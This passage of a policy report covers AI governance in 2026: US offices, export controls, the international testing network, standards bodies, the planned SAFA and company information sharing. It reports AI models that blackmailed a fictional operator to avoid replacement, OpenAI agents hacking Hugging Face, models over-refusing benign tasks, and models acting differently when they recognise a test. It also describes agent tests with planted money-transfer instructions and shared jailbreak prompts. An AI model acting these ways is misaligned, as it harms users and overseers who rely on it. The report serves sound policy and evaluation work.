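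The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and must report to the president within 120 days, by mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures, and the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings.

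The SI Force's most concrete result so far is a set of deadlines for September's voluntary accord, which originally had none. Task force members agreed the dates on 3 December with all six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The internal teams and outside auditors are due by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is also to announce a timetable for technical controls by then and have minimum internal standards for them in place a month later. The promise about board committees is weaker, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim" for a meeting by the end of January, as quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

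A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. None of the published deadlines requires a company to show its audit to a foreign government. Clayton can tell a foreign counterpart what the companies have agreed to do, but he would need the companies' consent, or a new law, to promise a copy of the audit results.

The table shows what each American office can offer, as of early December 2026.

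| Office | What it can offer a foreign counterpart | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Joint tests, shared methods, work on voluntary standards | Access to a model if the company refuses; a halt to a release |
| Treasury | Regular talks with China; a contact for alerts | Looser export controls; other agencies' test results |
| Commerce Department's export-control officials | Licences and exemptions | That a later decision will not cancel them |
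| NSA | Classified findings for intelligence partners | Findings that a foreign institute can publish |
| SI Force | Access to the president's senior advisers; pressure on the six companies | Legal duties for any company |

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Export controls have the quickest effect abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare described these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

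Trump's order, issued only ten days earlier, did not limit the government's existing power over exports. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's statement that "nothing in this section" authorised mandatory licensing of new models. This disclaimer appeared to rule out the use of export powers as well, but it covered only the voluntary testing scheme, so the order did not promise foreign governments steady access.

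The Commerce Department's restriction applied to foreign nationals. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A company that sells access online often does not know its users' nationalities, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew the models instead of blocking certain countries.

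For almost three weeks, foreign businesses with products built on these models had to switch to an older model or a competitor's. Foreign safety institutes would have lost access too unless the Commerce Department exempted them, even if both Anthropic and CAISI wanted the testing to continue. Any institute that relies on American models now has good reason to ask for a written exemption before it starts a long evaluation.

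The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. By October the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, no American office can withdraw the downloaded copies. Export controls used for safety could therefore move some users to models over which the United States has less influence. However, export controls are the only tool in the table that can quickly take a model away from users without its developer's agreement.

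### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which keeps its technical staff close to the ministers who negotiate. The institute tests models and advises the government, but it cannot fine a company or stop a release. Foreign institutes seeking joint tests and companies that want a model tested would go to it directly. The department makes the formal commitments. In April 2024, for example, the British science secretary and the American commerce secretary signed an agreement for their institutes to develop tests together. The Prime Minister leads on larger political projects such as the planned Manchester Compact. Britain's main weakness is that most of the models its institute tests belong to American companies, so the American government can cut off access, as it did in June.

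The European Union has gone furthest in combining expertise and legal power in one institution. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models, demand information from them and evaluate their models. Companies and foreign institutes would both start with the AI Office, which is simpler than dealing with five American offices. However, a developer may be less open with testers who work for the body that can fine it.

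The AI Office speaks for Europe on only some issues. The 27 member states remain responsible for national security, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. France and the EU have separate seats in the institutes' network. An American agency with evidence that an AI agent was attacking French hospitals would probably have to warn both the French government and the EU.

China divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. The Foreign Ministry speaks at the UN and announced the terms of the AI dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Commerce Ministry handles the trade consultations that include the dialogue. At home, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services offered to the public, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and many of its technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission,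 the economic planning agency, coordinates efforts to spread AI through the economy.

A less official contact for foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It brings together universities and research institutes such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It can arrange research exchanges and find the right experts, but it has no regulatory power, so any promise about the conduct of Chinese companies would have to come from a ministry. Vice-premier He Lifeng is better placed than Bessent to ensure such a promise is kept, because he ranks above the ministers whose departments would carry it out.

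### When offices disagree or change

Offices of the same government often send foreign counterparts different messages. On 8 September 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own on the output. Twelve days later, Bessent proposed the alert system, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported. In China, too, the Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development for safety reasons as "fear-mongering" in the same period that trade negotiators were praising the atmosphere of the talks. A government can accuse a rival while talking to it, but the rival then has to guess which office better indicates what will happen next.

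The gap between technical staff and negotiators is harder to manage. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the United States and China discuss how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build isolated test environments that can hold a capable model. Within the American government, CAISI and the NSA are more likely than the Treasury to have this knowledge. NSA staff could hardly discuss classified tests with China, so CAISI is the natural source of experts for the Treasury's delegation, although the mandate Lutnick described does not include helping to negotiate with China.

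James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought AI was not ready for arms control. He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so it would be more realistic to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. If he is right, talks on these topics are the most likely to succeed, and they are also the ones that most need technical staff.

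Name changes make it harder to follow who is responsible for what. NIST writes that CAISI founded the institutes' network in November 2024, but the office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The network also changed its name in December 2025. In September 2026, Bessent spoke of a "US-China AI dialogue". In November, The Straits Times reported, he spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence", because Trump had since ordered officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The order does not change earlier contracts or regulations, so partners will find both terms in American documents for years.

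Some offices' mandates changed along with their names. Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on security and voluntary industry standards. A partner that had agreed to study another risk, such as bias, with either office would have to ask whether the work could continue.

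### What unofficial dialogues add

Official talks between the United States and China leave out many of the people who understand frontier models best. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, called the lack of private-sector involvement a key weakness of the planned alert system. Unofficial dialogues can include company researchers and independent scientists.

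*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives detailed advice on how to run these dialogues. It concentrates on the risk that advanced AI systems could escape human control. Guest, Aird and Heide drew on research on comparable past events, studies of unofficial diplomacy and their own experience, so their advice is informed judgement rather than the result of testing different kinds of dialogue.

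One proposal for an international meeting on AI safety recommends that most participants have a technical background in AI and that they come from at least the United States and China. It also suggests inviting people from other countries so that nobody sees the meeting as a contest between the two powers. It warns that Chinese participants would probably have closer links with their government than the Americans would, which could limit what the Chinese could say and affect how others understood them. However, those links can also give ideas a shorter route to officials in Beijing. The proposal recommends meeting in a neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, keeping who said what confidential, and perhaps publishing a summary so that experts in each country would know that the others were worried too.

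They proposed discussing licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release, the tracking of large computing clusters, risk assessments by companies, and better monitoring of incidents. They told organisers not to assume that participants would agree with any of these measures.

The paper describes three main dangers of such dialogue. Talking about powerful AI might make participants more eager to race to build it. People who met their rivals might damage their careers, or officials might accuse them of conducting their own foreign policy. Participants might also give away technical knowledge that helped others build more capable systems, which would leave less time to prepare and bring more developers to the frontier. Organisers could limit this last danger by keeping to conceptual subjects and forbidding participants to share technical details.

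Under that last precaution, scientists can agree on general principles, but they can't show each other how to build a secure test environment. Guest and colleagues also advised organisers to avoid discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that only one side can win. Since then, military uses have been one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese leaders have agreed on substance. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. The advice may still be right for a meeting of computer scientists, but it would have led governments to avoid a subject on which they made progress.

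### The International Dialogues on AI Safety and official policy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closest to the meetings Guest and colleagues had in mind. They began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the month the advice appeared, and continued in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Participants proposed red lines in Beijing and called in Venice for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai they asked developers to provide assurances of safety before deployment. Leading scientists from rival countries have repeatedly signed specific joint statements, which is a good record for unofficial talks.

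It is much harder to show that the Dialogues changed official policy. The best example is the US-China alert channel, which resembles the emergency preparations the scientists had called for two years earlier. The military agreements are another possible example, since unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University had discussed limits on military AI before the leaders took up the subject. The order of events is consistent with influence in both cases, but this is weak evidence because officials could easily have reached the same ideas on their own.

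Incidents explain the change in American policy at least as well as unofficial talks do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials who had opposed new safety measures. In July, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trump signed his testing order after Anthropic's announcement, and Bessent proposed the alert system after the hack. Bessent presented the system as an American proposal and did not mention unofficial talks.

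The Dialogues' clearest influence is through their participants. Bengio helps lead two international reviews of the evidence and can bring arguments from the Dialogues into them. Yao is a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association. Both have spent years finding wording that American and Chinese scientists will sign.

Official talks can also influence unofficial ones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argued at the October event that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Experts with that approval could discuss incidents and testing methods with less risk to their careers, and their ministries would have more reason to listen to what they reported.

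## How governments share tests and how practice becomes a standard

Officials who negotiate over AI safety rely on technical staff to tell them what a model can do, and those staff need testing methods that their foreign counterparts will accept. Testing offices from nine countries and the European Union develop these methods together through the institutes' network. Kenya is the network's only African member, and India is not a member.

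In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. As coordinator, Britain leads the drafting of joint documents but has no authority over the other members. The new name fits the work better, since the members compare ways of measuring models and do not set limits on them. It probably also suited the American government, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

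### A joint test from start to finish

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. A wider group tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity in February 2025. Nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents that July. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026), a study of the members' roles, found no later published test.

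An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and take a series of steps by itself. Britain led the cybersecurity part of the July exercise, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that part step by step.

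The members first chose two models to test as agents, a large one whose developer keeps the weights private and a smaller one with published weights. They took most of the tasks from seven public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but vague, such as sending information to someone when two contacts had the same name. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent agreed to transfer stolen funds.

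Next, the institutes translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, producing about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 tools. Most countries started with machine translation and had native speakers check it. The tools caused the most trouble because they are code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

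Singapore then ran the main tests on Moonshot, testing software unrelated to the Chinese developer of that name. The software recorded each agent's instructions, reasoning, use of tools and final answer. Two more models acted as judges and graded these records. Staff at the institutes also graded the records, with the judges' grades on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the staff.

An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. It passed a task with a trap if it did the harmless part and ignored the hidden instruction. It passed a vague task if it asked for clarification or finished the job safely. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools in a vague task, so a fail could mean that the agent was dangerous, too cautious or incompetent. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the benign tasks.

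The large model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller model averaged 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some scores reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only rough evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

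The differences between languages are even less certain. There were only 156 tasks per language, and each model did them once. If those tasks were a random sample, a score of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small gaps between languages could easily be chance. The gap between the two models is more reliable because the large model did better in every language.

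The human graders disagreed with one automated judge on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. These disagreements are probably the exercise's most useful result, since institutes cannot test at scale without automated grading.

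The members published their findings without naming the models, which fits their stated aim of learning how to test agents. As a result, however, regulators cannot act on the scores and no developer has to answer for them.

### Who controls a joint test

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the leading institutes also ran the models and built the software for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had a smaller role but ran some tests of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the difference.

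Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they were also writing tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own methods. The automated judges disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the grading. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, so they could not tell whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

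They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would make joint tests slower to organise, but if one office runs every test, a mistake in its set-up affects everyone's results and nobody else can find it.

American participation has also weakened. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting but has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press. Its budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. The United States has the most prominent frontier developers, but it therefore contributes less public evidence about them than its partners might expect.

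### Agreed principles and the first best-practice guide

In February 2026 the network published the principles its members had agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use. They should check their results for errors, report each test separately and say how uncertain the findings are. The main findings should make sense to non-specialists, and tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

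Few researchers would object to any of this. The list of open questions covers harder matters. Members had not agreed on whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on what evaluators should prioritize when money is short, which information they should share, how much freedom a report template should allow, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

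Three members wrote papers on some of these questions before the network met again in Seoul in July. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. France's institute advised evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, and to run quick tests first and deeper ones only if those find something. Singapore's institute explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material that would help someone misuse a model or spoil a test.

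At about the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading. The guide builds on draft guidance from NIST. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. An evaluator could follow every instruction in it and learn little about the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

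The guide advises evaluators to divide their test questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore how the model responds, roughly 70 to 80 per cent to adjust prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will tend to overstate what the model can do.

Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record which company hosted the model, because two hosts can serve the same model with different capabilities. They should watch for models that look up the answers online or change their behaviour when they recognise a test. The guide advises using the same grading for every model but allows prompts to vary, since a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. This rule is sensible, but it means two careful institutes can still publish different scores.

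### How two institutes get different scores

Suppose two institutes give the same model 100 small programs and ask it to find a security flaw in each. The first uses a plain prompt, provides no tools, allows one attempt and has a specialist check the answers. The model finds 30 flaws. The second institute makes four changes to this set-up. The numbers are invented, but real evaluators make these choices.

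| Set-up | Flaws found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no tools, one attempt, specialist grading | 30 |
| Better prompt, so the model refuses less and understands the task | 36 |
| Tools added, so the model can run each program | 48 |
| Five attempts allowed, with any success counted | 67 |
| A judge model does the grading | 72 |

The increase from 48 to 67 comes from using pass@k, a measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose the model, with its tools, always solves 40 of the programs, never solves 20, and has a one-in-five chance on each attempt at the other 40. With one attempt it solves 40 plus about 8, or 48. The chance of failing all five attempts at one of the uncertain programs is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so with five attempts it solves about 27 of those 40, for a total of 67.

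The first institute measured roughly what a casual user would get. A score of 67 is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, provided the attacker can tell which of the five answers works. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The five points between 67 and 72 are an error, because the judge accepted wrong answers that the specialist would have rejected. A minister who saw only "30" and "72" might well conclude that one institute was incompetent.

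The institutes can find the cause by exchanging their logs and settings. The second can calculate its single-attempt score from its existing logs. A specialist can regrade a sample of the judge's decisions. To check whether the prompt or the tools are responsible, one institute has to repeat the test with the other's set-up, changing one thing at a time.

France and South Korea tried variations of this kind in the July 2025 exercise. The French institute noticed that the grading prompt asked the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote a simpler prompt, added a question about whether the tools had worked, and tried it on a different model. South Korea tested the large model five times at each of 11 levels of "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. Seah and colleagues report that it found no significant difference. Institutes therefore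 don't need to match every setting, but they have to test the settings to find out which ones matter.

### From proposal to standard at ISO and the IEC

The network's guide has no formal status outside the offices that wrote it. To turn a method into an international standard, its supporters can take it to ISO and the IEC, which have a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, the British Standards Institution and the Standardization Administration of China. Each country has one vote, including China, which is outside the institutes' network.

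A standard usually begins when a national body proposes it. The members vote on whether to start work, and two-thirds of those voting must support the proposal. In a committee the size of SC 42, at least five countries must also promise to supply experts. A working group of experts writes a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until they reach broad agreement.

All the national members of ISO and the IEC can then vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the draft needs no technical changes, ISO and the IEC can publish it. Otherwise, the members normally vote on a final text over eight weeks.

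The whole process usually takes about three years, during which a frontier developer may release many models. By comparison, the institutes' network finished a guide about seven months after its discussions in San Diego. The network had only ten members to satisfy and could leave out subjects they were not ready to settle. A slower process gives more countries a say and makes it harder for anyone to dismiss the result as one group's preference.

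Formal standards best suit things that change slowly, such as vocabulary, record-keeping and the competence of auditors. Test questions go out of date much faster, so a standard would do better to specify how evaluators should choose and replace them than to list the questions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified under it and still release a dangerous model, because the certificate covers the company's procedures and not the model's behaviour.

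National bodies recruit experts from companies, universities, government offices and consumer groups. ISO does not pay these experts, so their employers usually cover their time and travel. Large technology companies and consultancies can afford to send people for years and have a commercial interest in the result. Membership fees and sales of standards pay for much of the administration, which is why readers generally have to buy the documents. An AI safety institute can take part through its country's delegation, though committee work leaves its testers less time for testing.

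### How European standards gain legal effect

Under the EU's AI Act, following a voluntary standard can make a company's legal position much safer. The European Commission first requests the standard from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint AI committee writes a new text or adapts an international one. National bodies comment and vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. The Commission then checks the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

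From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although they can still challenge this with evidence. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so its writers have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

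The Commission made its main request in 2023 and wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some drafts skip the last vote if an earlier one had gone well. The EU has since moved the legal deadline for many high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The Commission gave the lack of these voluntary standards as one of its main reasons for seeking a delay.

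Some systems also need an outside assessor, and approving assessors takes time. In October 2026, BSI began a pilot scheme for high-risk biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their faces and other physical features. BSI reviews a company's technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, its model and data. But it was still waiting to become a "notified body", an organisation with authority to certify products under EU law. Until it becomes one, passing the review helps a company prepare for certification but does not certify its product.

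Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which the 2023 request did not cover. Until a European standard exists, their developers can use a code of practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in its guide that the code requires developers to show three things about their evaluations: the results reflect what the test was meant to measure, they hold outside the test, and others can reproduce them. These conditions are close to the network's own principles, so following its advice will make it easier for developers to meet their obligations in Europe.

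According to Piper Alderman, the Australian government wants to take a more direct route by writing its protections into law through the Australian AI Standards, and companies would have to respond as the standards and rules change. Such a law could keep up with new tests much better than one with fixed technical requirements. It would also let officials change companies' duties without a new vote in parliament, so the limits on that power will matter when the government publishes a bill.

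### The plan for SAFA

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would produce requirements faster by having the industry write them. It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He wanted the United States to have a federally overseen standards body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

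Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, which Bessent had worked on. The proposal stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. 李 reported that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The companies kept the idea of a standards body but went ahead without the federal oversight.

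OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month. SAFA is best regarded as a plan, because as of early December 2026 the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch or published a charter, a list of members or a standard.

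SAFA would support outside tests, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. Its three founders belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which developers share safety information. They want SAFA to have more power than the Forum to ensure companies follow its standards, and perhaps to take part directly in testing.

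The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Accrediting AI auditors would resemble FINRA's licensing, and setting safety standards would resemble its rule-making. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator that reviews its rules, whereas no regulator would review SAFA's.

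The planners disagree about whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests models before release, but some planners doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex work and want to supplement its tests with others. Hassabis had suggested that the standards body develop the test procedures and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on those that concern national security. This division would avoid some duplication. If SAFA and CAISI ran separate tests of the same risks, a developer could publicise whichever result it preferred.

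The people the planners have considered for SAFA might help it work with the government. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, also advises CAISI, and Condoleezza Rice, a possible leader, takes part in the SI Force. Appointing people with these ties would make it easier to exchange information but harder for outsiders to see who was checking whom. As of September, the planners had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

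SAFA would set benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. Under Hassabis's proposal, a model above the threshold would count as frontier regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they built such a model. SAFA's planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later. A small first round would be easier to manage, but it would miss open models whose developers cannot withdraw the weights after release.

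### Industry expertise and barriers to entry

The companies that build frontier models have seen failures that outsiders have not, and they can afford the staff and computing power that large-scale testing needs. For this reason, Hassabis argued that industry should provide most of the money. He also wanted to update the tests every quarter, which would let SAFA revise them about 12 times in the three years an ISO standard usually takes.

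Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them and who takes part. Cohere competes with SAFA's founders, so he has an interest in the matter, but the problem he describes is real. If large customers or governments required SAFA-approved audits, smaller developers would have to pay for them and follow rules their rivals wrote. Competitors that jointly set conditions for entering a market may also break competition law.

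Exempting models below the threshold would protect most small companies. It would not help a company such as Cohere that built a more capable model, because the company's established competitors would have set both the threshold and the tests. How serious this objection is depends on who can join and vote, which the planners had not decided in September. They could answer much of the objection by giving smaller developers and independent experts a majority on the committee that sets the threshold. That would slow decisions somewhat, though probably far less than requiring a vote among dozens of countries.

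The opposite worry is that the companies would go easy on themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the FINRA model excellent but wanted independent experts involved, because both the government and the companies could have conflicts of interest (Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*). A reader of his essay replied that if SAFA published its tests in advance, developers could train their models to recognise them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this but make it harder for smaller competitors to tell whether they had failed fairly.

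SAFA would also need acceptance outside the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign companies, particularly Chinese ones, would submit to an American body, and noted that the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the American market. SAFA could not offer that access without a law to back it. Foreign regulators could still use SAFA's audits as evidence, but they would not have to accept them unless their governments agreed to mutual recognition. The EU already has its own standards and assessors, and would probably want to see how SAFA's auditors worked before relying on them.

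## What companies share with each other and what competition law permits

Frontier developers began sharing safety information before SAFA. They warn each other about attacks, and two of them have tested each other's models. These exchanges carry little legal risk as long as each company decides for itself what to build and release. The risk grows when rivals make those decisions together, because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists largely to prevent such coordination.

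### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about risks to public safety and national security, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Members can report vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak" prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. They can also report threats, such as an attempt to steal or misuse a model, and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Microsoft found a prompt that made its chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen, it could send the prompt to the other five members, and they could block it before anyone published it.

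The Forum announced these categories but did not publish the agreement. Outsiders don't know how many warnings the companies have exchanged, how quickly they sent them or whether the recipients fixed anything. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can keep an embarrassing flaw to itself. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed the agreement in 2025.

Warnings about jailbreaks and intrusions create little antitrust risk, because a competitor can do little with them except protect its own users. Sharing information about capabilities is riskier. If Google told OpenAI what an unreleased model could do, OpenAI would also learn how far ahead Google was and might change its own release plans. A company can reduce this risk by describing only the dangerous ability and leaving out the model's general performance and release date.

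### Testing each other's models in 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards for the other's testers, who wanted to see how the models themselves would behave.

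In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. They therefore made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks.

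Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's models to help simulated users with harmful plans. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them.

The results were not a fair ranking, because Anthropic had developed its tests on Claude and knew much less about how to get the best from OpenAI's models. Neither company saw the other's training data or unreleased systems, and both have since replaced all the models involved. The exercise is more useful as a precedent. Competition law was hardly an obstacle, because the two companies tested products already on sale, published what they found and promised nothing about future models.

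### From summer talks to the White House accord

The talks of summer 2026 were more ambitious. In July, leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That month the White House was discussing voluntary standards for new models with them, and it had sent them a draft by 27 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in mid-September that OpenAI had also been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

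The White House talks led to the AI Responsibility Accord of 29 September, the voluntary agreement whose deadlines the SI Force settled in December. It has four layers of control: technical controls on a company's models, an internal team to monitor them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. It also provides for regular meetings.

Each of the six signatories can set up all four layers without knowing what the others are doing, so the controls raise few antitrust problems. In the meetings, comparing ways to check an auditor's work is fairly safe, but discussing which company should delay its next model is risky, even with officials in the room. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity,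 because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

### Amodei's three steps

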